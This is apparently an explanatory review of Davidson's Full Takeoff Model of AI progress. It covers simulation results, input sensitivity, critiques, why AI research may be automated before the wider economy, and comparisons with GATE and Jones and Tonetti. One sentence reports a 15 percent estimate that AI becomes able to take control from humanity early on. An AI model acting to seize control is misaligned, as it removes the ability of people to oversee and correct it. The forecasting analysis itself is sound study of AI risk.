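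Some combinations of inputs contradict what people already knew about AI. If AGI required 10^29 operations and the gap were 4 orders of magnitude, AI could perform 20 percent of tasks at 10^25 operations, only about three times as many as the largest training run of 2022 used. The model's curve would then imply that AI could already do more than a tenth of the economy's cognitive tasks. Davidson rejected any model run in which AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of tasks in the economy or more than 5 percent of tasks in AI research, and redrew the inputs until the run passed. He did not redraw the AGI requirement, because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for the fact that AGI did not seem close.

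This filter mostly removes wide gaps that come with low AGI requirements, and it reduces the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The narrower gap shortens the typical takeoff to about four years, from five in the best-guess run. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortens it further, to about three years.

### The results

Davidson's median AGI requirement of 10^36 operations is higher than some other forecasters expect, so he repeated the analysis with a median of about 10^31. The table gives both sets of results, with takeoff times in years.

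| Percentile | 100 percent of economy, standard run | Takeoff, economy | Takeoff, AI research | 100 percent of economy, lower requirement | Takeoff, economy | Takeoff, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2027.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2028.6 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 2033.7 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 2044.1 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
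| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 14.6 | 2054.9 | 6.1 | 9.1 |

The percentiles in each column are separate, so a row doesn't describe a single simulation. Subtracting the median takeoff time from the median date gives only a rough idea of when AI passes 20 percent, which for the economy would be around 2040. The takeoff times also leave out every run in which AI has not reached 100 percent by 2100. That is at least a tenth of the standard runs, and many of them would presumably have had long takeoffs. (The text of Davidson's summary gives 11 years for the 90th percentile in the economy, although its table gives 12.5.)

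The date of full automation is much less certain than the takeoff time. In the standard run, the middle 60 percent of dates cover almost 38 years, while the middle 60 percent of takeoff times for the economy cover about six. Reducing the median AGI requirement by a factor of 100,000 brings the median date forward by almost ten years, but shortens the median takeoff by only 1.2 years in the economy and 0.6 years in AI research.

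A few of the simulations have already turned out wrong. In one percent of the standard runs, AI reached the 100 percent milestone in the economy before late 2025. With the lower requirement, a tenth of the runs reached it before the start of 2027. If nothing else had changed, removing these runs would make the median of the rest slightly later.

### Davidson's own forecast

Davidson's own median takeoff time is 3 years for the economy and 5 years for AI research, close to the simulations, but his range is wider. His 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.3 and 20 years for the economy, and 1 and 25 years for AI research.

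The wider range reflects two things that the model leaves out. First, AI might improve in a sudden jump that crosses even a large gap almost at once. Mainly for this reason, Davidson added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year. He put the chance of a jump equivalent to more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6 percent. Second, developers need time to gather data and put AI to work, and researchers need time to move to new tasks, so without a jump he expects takeoff to last about 30 percent longer than in the simulations. He didn't allow for an unusually large effort to slow AI down over concerns about its dangers.

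His earlier post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), about the draft report, shows how much these personal forecasts depend on the AGI requirement. He gave a 25 percent chance that takeoff in the economy would last less than a year, based on a median requirement of 10^36, but would have given 40 percent with a median of 10^31. He warned that further evidence could easily change all of his probabilities.

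### A second set of medians

Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median AGI date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, rather than 2043 and 2.9 years. It also attributes these figures to a Monte Carlo analysis, but the document has no date or version number, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Chance probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because with 10,000 runs, random variation would typically move the median takeoff time by about 0.05 years and the median date by a few months. Epoch and Davidson both calculate takeoff time using only runs that reach AGI before 2100, so that doesn't explain it either. Most likely, the two analyses used different inputs or different versions of the code. The disagreement is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, but it is a reason not to treat 2043 as a precise result.

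### The inputs that matter most

To find out which inputs drive the takeoff time, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while keeping the rest fixed. He ranked them as follows:

1. the training requirement for AGI
2. the effective compute gap
3. the penalty for having many researchers work at the same time
4. software returns, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research
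5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the general economy
6. how strongly the tasks that still need people hold back research
7. how far extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run

The two most important inputs are also among the hardest to measure. Nobody has trained AGI or an AI that can do 20 percent of the economy's tasks, so nobody can measure either threshold directly. The ranking of inputs by importance depends on how wide a range Davidson chose for each, and changing one input at a time can miss effects that appear only when several change together.

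In the model, a millionfold increase in the AGI requirement delays full automation by only 12 years if the gap also widens from 3 to 6 orders of magnitude. The date is 2038 with a requirement of 10^33 operations and 2050 with 10^39. The wider gap limits the delay because it lets AI start helping with research long before AGI. Cotra's framework, which leaves out this help, gives 2043 and 2062 for transformative AI with the same two requirements.

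In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson also reports that he could seldom get the model to produce a takeoff of more than ten years in the economy without an AGI requirement of at least 10^38. He reasons that AI able to do a fifth of all cognitive work would attract huge investment and speed up research, so if ten years of such rapid progress still weren't enough, AGI would have to be extremely hard to train. But the model assumes that investment keeps rising and that data never runs short. If investors lost interest after some early successes, or if the remaining tasks needed data that was slow to collect, takeoff could be long even with a moderate AGI requirement.

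### Longer takeoff, earlier AGI

If the AGI requirement stays the same, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but makes AGI arrive earlier. Davidson found by experimenting with the model that shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by about three years. A later date is therefore not necessarily better for someone worried about a sudden transition.

This relationship holds only if the other inputs stay fixed, but whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate might also make earlier AI less useful in research. With the same AGI requirement, the model gives both a longer takeoff and a later AGI if the gap is 7 orders of magnitude instead of 4, the bottleneck in research is much stronger (a ρ of −1.25 instead of −0.5), and extra thinking time cannot replace training.

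Another problem is that assuming the hardest tasks need more training can make the model predict earlier automation of the easiest ones. This happens because the model spaces the thresholds between and below the 20 and 100 percent milestones at fixed fractions of the gap between those two. In the best guess, AI can perform 5 percent of tasks at about 10^30.6 operations, 20 percent at 10^32 and all of them at 10^36. Suppose someone thinks the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more training than this but keeps the 20 percent threshold. Raising the AGI requirement to 10^39 and the gap to 7 orders of magnitude lowers the 5 percent threshold to 10^29.5. Wake-up, which begins when AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, then comes about two and a half years earlier.

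It is strange that evidence about only the hardest tasks makes the easiest ones easier. Linking the thresholds makes some sense, because if tasks differ widely in difficulty above the 20 percent mark, they may differ widely below it too. But the link considerably shortens takeoff in this example, which would last about 11 years instead of 8.6 if the thresholds below 20 percent stayed at their best-guess values.

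### Arguments for later dates

In a December 2023 review on the forum LessWrong, Kannegieter gives five arguments for later dates. The easiest to test is about how much work is duplicated when many researchers work at once. The model allows for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. Davidson used 0.7, so doubling the number of researchers increases their combined contribution by a factor of about 1.6. Kannegieter cites estimates of 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning. At 0.13, ten researchers would need more than 2,000 additional colleagues to double their combined contribution.

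In the best-guess version of the public model that Kannegieter used, lowering the power from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. With some more aggressive inputs, the delay is only two or three years. Davidson replied that his growth rates for research already tracked the number of useful researchers, not spending that rising salaries might absorb. He also expected the penalty to be smaller for AI, because hiring more people usually lowers their average quality, but running more copies of an AI doesn't.

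A severe penalty also makes faster thinking more valuable. If the power is 0.1, ten copies of an AI researcher contribute only about 1.26 times as much as one copy, but one copy thinking ten times as fast could do ten times as much. The penalty could therefore slow progress before AGI and make the acceleration afterwards more abrupt.

Two more of Kannegieter's arguments concern the model's definition of effective compute. One is that lawsuits, publishers' restrictions and AI-generated text could make good training data scarce. The other is that more computing power won't give 2020-style systems the common sense and abstract reasoning that many jobs require. Davidson largely accepted the point about data, but thought AI-generated data might eventually be better than random internet text. He also thought abstraction might improve with scale, though full automation might still require new algorithms.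 The second argument relied on evidence from systems available in 2023 or earlier, so it is now a weak reason to expect a delay. The data argument holds up better because the model leaves out data altogether.

The review also argues that automation would raise GDP by less than the model assumes. Firms might replace workers with AI that does the job worse but costs much less, and displaced workers often take jobs where they are less productive. Davidson agreed that his GDP assumptions were too aggressive. He doubted that this mattered much for AI progress, which depends more on the share of GDP invested in AI. It would matter if disappointing economic results delayed the surge in investment.

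Finally, Kannegieter argues that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could destroy the factories that make most of the world's leading chips and delay progress by about 20 months. This is more a reason to allow for bad luck than a fault in the equations. Even a one-in-three chance of an invasion before AGI would mean an average delay of about seven months.

One of Davidson's own arguments for a slow takeoff is that AI took decades to get from beginner to champion in chess, Go and draughts (checkers). This is a reason for some scepticism about a forecast that AI will cross the human range on most paid work in under ten years. But investment in game-playing AI grew more slowly, and the programs didn't help to develop their successors. The range among people who play for a living is also more relevant to paid work, and it is much narrower than the range from beginner to champion.

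### What later data change

The model started with Davidson's cautious assumption that software efficiency for training AGI had been doubling every two and a half years, although most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. He wrote that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put algorithmic progress over the preceding decade at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling about every nine months.

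In the median of the simulations, software doesn't improve that fast until the last two years before full automation. Five years before, it is doubling every 2.4 years, and two years before, every 1.2 years. Progress on existing tasks may be a poor guide to progress towards AGI, so this doesn't mean that AGI is less than two years away. But if the faster measurements are right, software improves too slowly at the start of the simulations.

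Training runs have also grown faster than expected. Epoch's later data on algorithms and training runs imply that effective compute has been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. Growing from the largest run of 2022 to 10^36 operations would take 29 years at the original rate but 11 years at the faster one, which would bring effective compute there in about 2033 without any extra acceleration from AI. This extrapolation is optimistic because part of the growth comes from the largest run using a rising fraction of chips, which cannot keep rising indefinitely.

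Davidson expected the surge in investment, or "wake-up", to begin around 2034. Spending was already climbing steeply by the mid-2020s, but the model treats wake-up as a single switch, so it is hard to say whether this growth counts. Cotra has since moved her median earlier, to about 2040, partly because Davidson's work persuaded her. Combining his model with her other revisions would probably give a date earlier than 2043.

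The public version of the model produces much earlier dates with inputs that some forecasters find more plausible. Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs are an AGI requirement of 3 × 10^29 operations, a gap of 2 orders of magnitude, and software returns of 2.5 instead of 1.25. With these, the model projects that AI can automate 4 percent of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32 percent in 2026, and that progress becomes explosive in mid-2028. Kokotajlo had expected AGI at about that time before he used the model, so the result shows that his view is compatible with the equations but isn't independent evidence for the date.

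Davidson's more recent modelling covers a later stage. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the deployment of AI that can automate AI research and estimates how far and how fast software improves from there. Its inputs include software returns and the penalty for parallel work, both among the four most important inputs in 2023.

A full update of the older model would have to speed up its inputs and reapply the filter, rejecting runs in which AI can do much less by 2026 than it actually can. These changes would probably make the dates earlier. Their effect on takeoff time is harder to predict, because faster software progress shortens it, but larger training runs before the 20 percent milestone leave less room for a surge afterward.

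## Why does AI research cross the thresholds before the rest of the economy?

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI research crosses the 20 and 100 percent thresholds before the rest of the economy mainly because Davidson assumed that it is easier to automate. The simulation calculates the resulting gap in years, which depends on how fast AI is improving at the time.

### The research discount

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has separate levels of automation for goods and services and for research, which covers both chips and software, so Davidson can give research its own training requirements. These are lower than the requirements for the economy by a factor called the research discount. If the discount is 10 and training AI to perform 20 percent of the economy's tasks takes 10^32 effective operations, training it to perform 20 percent of the tasks in AI research takes only 10^31.

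Davidson describes the requirements for research as "slightly lower". He suggests, for example, that AI may have automated 40 percent of research tasks by the time it can readily automate 20 percent of tasks in the economy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he calls 40 percent a somewhat aggressive guess. His conservative guess is 20 percent, the same as for the economy.

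The 40 percent guess corresponds to a discount of roughly 10. If the tasks were spread evenly over the best-guess gap of 4 orders of magnitude, each order of magnitude would add 20 percentage points, so AI would reach 40 percent of tasks with ten times the training it needed for 20 percent. In the model, later steps add more tasks than earlier ones, so the discount is somewhat above 10. If the gap were only 2 orders of magnitude, a discount of 10 would make more difference, putting AI research at 60 percent when the economy was at 20.

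Davidson's summary is ambiguous about whether the best-guess run includes a discount for research. He writes that the model has lower requirements for research, and he doesn't exempt any run. But he also says the median takeoff in the simulations is shorter than the best-guess one partly because the simulations allow for research being easier to automate. That would make little sense if the best-guess run already allowed for this to the same extent.

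A comparison in the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that the best-guess run sets lower training requirements for AI research than for the economy. Without any help from AI, going from 20 to 100 percent takes 14.0 years in the economy and 12.5 in AI research. If the requirements were the same, the two times should be almost equal. The difference in requirements is probably modest in the best-guess run and much larger in some of the random draws. This would also fit a footnote in which Davidson says the simulations put weight on AI research being "significantly" easier to automate.

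Part of AI research's lead doesn't depend on the discount. Both milestones also require enough computing power to replace the people doing the work, and there are far fewer AI researchers than workers in the whole economy. If AGI were easy to train and arrived while chips were still scarce, AI research could cross the milestones first even without the discount.

### Starting earlier but taking longer

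AI research reaches 20 percent first, but its median takeoff time, from 20 to 100 percent, is longer, at 4.3 years compared with 2.9 for the economy. Davidson's explanation is that if research is much easier to automate, AI will already have automated most of it by the time the economy reaches 20 percent. AI is therefore already speeding up progress considerably when the economy's takeoff begins, whereas research begins its takeoff with much less help from AI.

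The relationship between the two takeoff times follows from simple arithmetic. The research lead is the number of years by which AI research crosses a milestone before the economy does. For any set of four dates:

research takeoff time − economy takeoff time = research lead at 20 percent − research lead at 100 percent

AI research takes longer than the rest of the economy to go from 20 to 100 percent automation if its lead shrinks along the way. The lead shrinks if AI progress speeds up, because a fixed increase in effective compute then takes less time.

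Suppose the discount is 10 at every level of automation and the gap is 4 orders of magnitude. The economy then needs one more order of magnitude of effective compute than research to reach the same milestone. If effective compute is growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year when research reaches 20 percent, the economy reaches 20 percent two years later. If growth has risen to 2 orders of magnitude a year by the time research reaches 100 percent, the economy follows half a year later. The dates below are invented, and assume that the 3 orders of magnitude between the economy reaching 20 percent and research reaching 100 percent take three years.

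| | 20 percent | 100 percent | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | start of 2030 | start of 2035 | 5 years |
| Goods and services | start of 2032 | middle of 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Research lead | 2 years | 0.5 years | |

Going from 20 to 100 percent of tasks covers 4 orders of magnitude in both AI research and the economy, and the two ranges share 3 of them. Research also covers a slow stretch at the beginning, which takes two years, while the economy covers a fast stretch at the end, which takes half a year. Research therefore takes 1.5 years longer, even if its last tasks aren't unusually hard.

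If progress slowed instead, research would have the shorter takeoff. This happens in the runs without help from AI, where effective compute grows more slowly once the largest training run can no longer use a growing share of the world's chips. In those runs, research's lead over the rest of the economy grows by 1.5 years between the two milestones.

The spread of results in the main simulations also fits this explanation. Takeoff lasts longer in research than in the economy at every percentile that Davidson reports, but the proportional difference is greatest when takeoff is short. At the 1st percentile, takeoff lasts 0.9 years in research and 0.3 in the economy, compared with 30.7 and 28 years at the 99th. Progress generally accelerates most sharply in short takeoffs, so the research lead should shrink most in them.

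The median takeoff is 1.4 years longer for research than for the economy, but the typical difference within a simulation can be larger or smaller. Suppose three simulations give economy takeoffs of 1, 3 and 10 years, and research takeoffs of 5, 4 and 10.5 years respectively. The medians are 3 and 5 years, which differ by 2 years. But research takes 4, 1 and 0.5 years longer in the individual simulations, so the median difference is 1 year.

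Calculating the length of research's lead requires the dates on which both sectors cross the same milestone. Even the correct difference in duration is not enough. If research takes 1.4 years longer than the economy to go from 20 to 100 percent in some simulation, its lead might have fallen from 2 years to 0.6, or from 5 years to 3.6. Research might even have started 0.4 years ahead and finished 1 year behind.

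### Why AI research might be easier to automate

Davidson gives his reasons for the discount in a footnote to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. AI has plenty of code to learn from, AI research rarely involves handling physical objects, and AI was already helping with that research in 2023. He also expects developers to concentrate on automating their own work because they understand the tasks, don't have to market the result or get it approved by a regulator, and will find faster AI research very valuable as AGI approaches.

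Only some of these reasons support a lower training requirement. The absence of a regulator makes it easier to use AI for a task but doesn't make the task easier to learn. Since the milestones measure what AI could do, easy adoption mostly affects how soon AI actually does the work. The developers' knowledge of their own field matters for both adoption and learning. They can collect examples of the tasks they know and build tests for them, which should help AI learn those tasks sooner.

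AI research's advantage comes more from its data than from its lack of manual labour. The milestones leave out purely physical work in every sector, but AI still has to learn the cognitive side of manual trades, and there is much less recorded data for this than for writing code.

In the same post, Davidson lists features that make a task suit AI better than people. AI does relatively well if:

- feedback comes quickly
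- training data is easy to collect
- checking an answer is easier than producing one
- mistakes do little damage
- skills learned in simulation don't have to carry over to the physical world

Much of the programming in AI research has all of these features. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time. In driving, by contrast, a single mistake can kill someone, and a simulated road is an imperfect substitute for a real one.

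Other parts of AI research do badly on the same list. Researchers who spend six months on a new training method may not know whether they chose well until the six months are over, and they never find out how well the rejected alternatives would have worked. This suggests that AI will have an advantage in the first 20 percent of research tasks but a smaller one, or none, in the last few, a difference that is lost when the same discount is applied at every level of automation.

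The model also uses one level of automation for both software and chip research. Better algorithms exist entirely on computers, but a new chip design eventually has to go through a factory. Davidson expects AI companies to be especially keen to use AI for software research, and says that new people can take years to become useful in hardware research. The lead the model gives AI research is therefore probably too short for software or too long for chips.

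### Delays in putting AI to work

Organisations would take longer to adopt AI than the Full Takeoff Model assumes, and the delay would probably be much greater in the rest of the economy than in AI research.

Davidson expects AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of the economy's tasks to being able to do 100 percent in about three years. But he guesses that going from actual use in 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent would take about ten years, provided that the AI does what people intend. Computers and the internet took decades to noticeably affect GDP growth. Workers and companies whose income is at risk will try to block the change, and people may be reluctant to leave important decisions to AI even if there is good evidence that it is safe.

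He thinks these obstacles are weaker in AI research, and expects AI to be used there fairly soon after it becomes capable of the work. In his summary, he gives a similar reason for expecting short delays in chip production. Neither activity deals directly with the public, so both face fewer regulations and have no customers who might object to AI.

As a result, the takeoff times may come in the reverse order when measured by actual use. Davidson's median forecast for the research crossing, measured by capability, is five years. If use keeps pace with capability, research will take about five years and the economy about ten. By the arithmetic above, the research lead would then grow by about five years between the two milestones instead of shrinking. This calculation is rough, because it combines a median with a looser guess and treats 95 percent as if it were 100. But it shows that AI could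 be used to automate research long before the rest of the economy, even if it becomes capable of automating both at nearly the same time.

AI companies could also lengthen AI research's lead by keeping their best systems for themselves. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggests that a company may prefer to use its most capable AI to develop a better one instead of selling it. Once it stopped gaining much from this, it might release far more advanced systems all at once. But he thinks such a company would still sell some AI to earn money and attract investors, and that its competitors might specialise in selling AI. He gives about a 15 percent chance that AI will become able to take control from humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy, not counting its work in AI research. That sum corresponds to about 6 percent of cognitive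 tasks, although he expects an AI able to take control to be capable of more than 60 percent and probably more than 85 percent.

The model also leaves out the delay from people changing jobs. Davidson points out that this delay matters most if AI takes over whole occupations, because the workers then need new ones, and less if AI takes over part of a job and the same person does the rest. He cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who found in 2018 that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations but all of the tasks in very few.

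AI research probably belongs to the easier case. An engineer who no longer has to write code can spend the time designing experiments or interpreting results, whereas a lorry driver replaced by a self-driving vehicle can't do more of another part of the job. The advantage wouldn't last indefinitely, because someone who is good at writing code may not be good at deciding what to investigate.

### The case for broad automation first

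In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett instead expect AI to take over work throughout the economy before it fully automates research. In their view, deliberate research contributes less to economic growth than people generally think, and most of its benefits go to others rather than the company that pays for it. Companies will therefore have more reason to use AI for other work. They also argue that research jobs are much harder to automate than they seem.

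Davidson estimated in 2023 that the world's workers earn roughly 400 times as much as is spent on hardware and AI software research. This supports the argument that companies have an incentive to sell AI outside AI research, where the market is much larger.

But this is mainly an argument about where companies will use AI, whereas the milestones measure what AI can do. Where companies use AI does affect what it can do, since a company that earns its money from accountants will collect accounting data and train its AI accordingly. Still, an AI company can profit from a research assistant without selling it, by using it to build a better model and selling that model to the whole economy. Competitors may copy some of the ideas, but the company should capture more of the benefit than most companies do from general research. Erdil and Barnett's argument about lost benefits therefore applies less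 strongly to AI research than to research in general.

The two sides also disagree less about the order than it first appears, because broad automation of the economy can come before full automation of AI research even if research reaches every percentage first. In the illustrative table, AI research is ahead at both milestones, yet AI could readily automate 20 percent of the economy's tasks three years before it could automate all of AI research. If tasks are spread evenly across the gap between the 20 and 100 percent milestones, AI could automate about 80 percent of the economy's tasks by the time it can automate all of AI research.

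AI research could reach 100 percent before the economy reached 20 percent only if the discount exceeded the whole effective compute gap. With a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, the discount would have to be more than 10,000, about a thousand times what Davidson's 40 percent example implies. With a discount of around 10, a laboratory could still automate all its research while the rest of the economy hardly changed, but only because of delays in using AI that could already do most other work.

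A stronger challenge to the model is that the economy might reach 20 percent first, if much of its routine work turned out to be easier to automate than anything in AI research. Davidson notes that people may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive work of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, with methods that came nowhere near automating all of it. Simple AI might likewise take over a large part of today's clerical work without being much use to researchers. Which crosses first depends on whether programming, which is unusually well suited to AI, makes up a larger share of the value of AI research than easy office tasks make up of the value of work in the economy. Davidson's reasons make it plausible that programming's share is larger, but don't establish it.

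To automate 100 percent of AI research tasks, AI must be able to judge which experiments are worth running, and for the reasons given above, it may learn to do this later than almost anything else. If so, research might reach 20 percent two years before the economy but reach 100 percent one year after it. Its takeoff would then last three years longer than the economy's, and in this case the last research tasks would be the cause.

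How far AI research could trail the rest of the economy depends on what "100 percent" means. AI research is part of the economy, so AI that could do every cognitive task could also do AI research. But in practice the milestone means nearly all tasks, and spending on AI research is only about a quarter of one percent of what workers earn. So AI could pass the economy's milestone by doing almost everything else while people still chose which research experiments to run. The model can't produce this result if the discount for research is the same at every level.

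One possible reply is that large amounts of computing power could make up for poor judgement. Davidson expects that if AGI takes until after about 2035, there will be enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI available. He thinks that having them propose many answers and keeping the best might fully automate AI research much sooner. This works well when checking an idea takes little computing power. In AI research, though, checking an idea often requires a large experiment, and good judgement is supposed to save computing power by reducing the need for such experiments.

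In his other reply, Davidson says he used to give more weight to the worry that AI might automate 90 percent of tasks and then stall on the final 10 percent. He now thinks that AI able to do 90 percent of cognitive work would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that the remainder would soon follow. This doesn't settle whether research or the economy would be fully automated first, but it suggests that AI would become able to do all the tasks in one soon after the other.

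## How do other models date the same thresholds?

In Davidson's model, AI research is automated earlier than the wider economy mainly because it has its own, lower training requirements. Among later models, Epoch's GATE and a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti track automation across the whole economy, while the AI Futures Model and a simpler model from METR track it only inside AI companies. None of the four gives dates for 20 and 100 percent automation in both the economy and AI research, so comparing them with Davidson's requires first working out what each one counts as automated.

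### GATE

Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. The paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop much like Davidson's, in which investment raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

The models differ mainly in how they set investment. Davidson wrote the growth of investment into his model, with a jump, or "wake-up", when AI can automate 6 percent of tasks. GATE has a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who divides output between consumption and investment to maximise the lifetime welfare of a typical household. By default, the planner knows in advance how much computing power each further task will require, and that AI will eventually do them all. The planner therefore needs no wake-up and invests heavily before AI has earned anything, because the eventual gains are so large.

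With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) lists this among the model's unrealistic predictions. Epoch AI's later article *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about half of what the world's workers earn. Actual spending on AI computing power at the start of the simulation was about $200 billion, by a rough estimate in Epoch AI's documentation. Any date from the default run therefore depends on AI investment about a hundred times the actual level.

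Users can make the planner less certain. Suppose investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never get beyond half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it will stop at 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it will reach all of them. When AI passes the halfway mark, the model splits the ruled-out 50 percent equally between the other two possibilities, raising them to 55 and 45 percent. (The usual rules of probability would give 60 and 40.) This uncertainty reduces early investment and slows automation.

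The automated share of tasks stays at its starting level until effective compute passes a threshold, then rises by the same amount with every further tenfold increase until it reaches 100 percent. By default, the rise begins at 10^30.6 operations, and full automation takes 10^36.5, close to Davidson's 10^36. If the starting share is near zero, AI can do about half of all tasks at 10^33.5.

The 20 percent milestone can't be placed precisely on this line. The documentation describes the lower threshold as the point where automation begins to rise, but its formula treats it as the point where AI can do 20 percent of tasks. AI reaches 20 percent at about 10^31.7 operations on the first reading and at 10^30.6, less than a tenth as much, on the second.

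In GATE, extra thinking time can bring full automation forward. It can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training, so a training run of 10^34 operations is enough to make every task automatable. But the hardest tasks would then take 100,000 times as much computing power to perform as they would after a full-sized run, so the planner might leave them to people for some time.

Another choice probably makes GATE's dates too late. Epoch took the figure of 10^36.5 operations from Cotra's 2020 report, where it was based on 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures software efficiency from 2025. The documentation mentions no adjustment for the difference. The paper cites estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, five years of progress would have cut the requirement by a factor of 13 to 100.

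GATE defines "full automation" as the automation of every economically useful task, and doesn't distinguish between cognitive and physical work. Epoch acknowledges that the model assumes AI can replace people at every task without a body, though in practice it would often need robots. GATE's endpoint therefore covers more tasks than Davidson's, but it is no harder to reach within the model.

### Does AI automate research in GATE?

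Descriptions of GATE disagree about this. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* groups it with Davidson's model, as one that splits AI research into tasks and tracks how many of them AI has taken over. But the equations in Epoch's paper contain no research tasks. For software, before any allowance for physical limits, the equation is:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

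S is the current level of software efficiency, and I is spending on software research in dollars. The exponent φ sets how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises, λ sets how much extra spending helps, and θ fits the equation to the observed rate of progress. Epoch used total spending to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately.

AI therefore speeds up research in GATE only by making the world richer, which allows the planner to spend more. At any given level of efficiency, the same research spending produces the same progress whether AI can do all of the researchers' work or none of it. Extra spending has only a weak effect on hardware progress. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling annual spending on hardware research speeds up progress by about 10 percent, and multiplying it by ten speeds it up by about 38 percent. GATE also has only one automated share, which covers the whole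 economy, so AI research cannot be automated ahead of the wider economy in the model.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the paper for Epoch in *Comments from Ryan* after reading it for about three hours. He thought GATE showed better than earlier models how the earnings from automation pay for more chip factories. But he called its assumptions about the hardest questions "fatal", because they amounted to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. He couldn't tell how the model accounted for AI becoming a better researcher with more training, or for AI speeding up the construction of factories. When he ran the online version, even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he thought most likely.

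Greenblatt was also unsure how the model reduces the returns to software research near their limit, but the paper gives an equation for this. His larger objection still holds, because in the model AI doesn't directly raise research productivity, and once a training run exceeds the requirement for full automation, further training doesn't make AI more useful.

Epoch reports that even with modest returns to research, the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, or by about 2045. Meanwhile, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3 percent a year, with the gains arriving over roughly a decade. Epoch doesn't present these results as its own forecast. It recommends using GATE to study general patterns, such as the incentive to invest long before AI pays off, and warns that the exact numbers are much less reliable.

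### Jones and Tonetti

Epoch's planner works backwards from a future in which AI does everything. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, instead estimate how much automation has contributed to US growth since 1950 and project the same process forward. They warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms replace a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Across the sectors they studied, Jones and Tonetti found that the productivity of capital at given tasks had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. At 3 points a year, a machine that is just good enough to replace a worker becomes twice as good relative to a worker in about 23 years.

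Almost all of the growth they measured depends on this difference. In the US private business sector since 1950, improvement in people's productivity and all other sources of productivity growth together came to about −0.1 percent a year. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, machines would still have improved at the few tasks they already did, but 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared.

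No statistical office records which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti based these estimates on a list from ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. They call this a "heroic measurement". They also had to assume that the tasks firms automated at any given time had higher than average labour costs. The 3-point gap is plausible for a period in which computers improved so quickly, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the list.

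In the model, rapidly improving machines haven't produced ever faster growth because of strong bottlenecks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links. Even when machines do most tasks, people's work improves slowly and holds output back.

In the projections, machines take over tasks in research as well as production, so new ideas improve machines and better machines help find new ideas. Jones and Tonetti ran two versions. In one, AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector. Growth speeds up for at least the next 50 years but reaches only 2.5 percent a year in 2075, half the 5 percent that the *Takeoff speeds report* uses to mark the start of a takeoff in GDP.

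In the other version, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth then accelerates until income becomes infinite in about 2060. Infinite income shouldn't be taken literally, but the model reaches it only when the last weak links have gone, so 2060 is the closest thing in the paper to a date for full automation. Even in this version, which the two economists describe as extreme, reaching that point takes more than 30 years.

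At least one estimate in economics is more cautious than the slow acceleration. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimate 0.7 points.

The model has no equivalent of the 20 percent milestone. It has a fixed set of tasks and counts how many are performed by capital of any kind. Tilling the soil, for example, is a single task that people did by hand, then with an ox, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. By this measure, the US economy presumably passed 20 percent long ago. The model also dates automation by when firms find it worthwhile, whereas Davidson's milestones mark when AI could do the work.

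### The AI Futures Model

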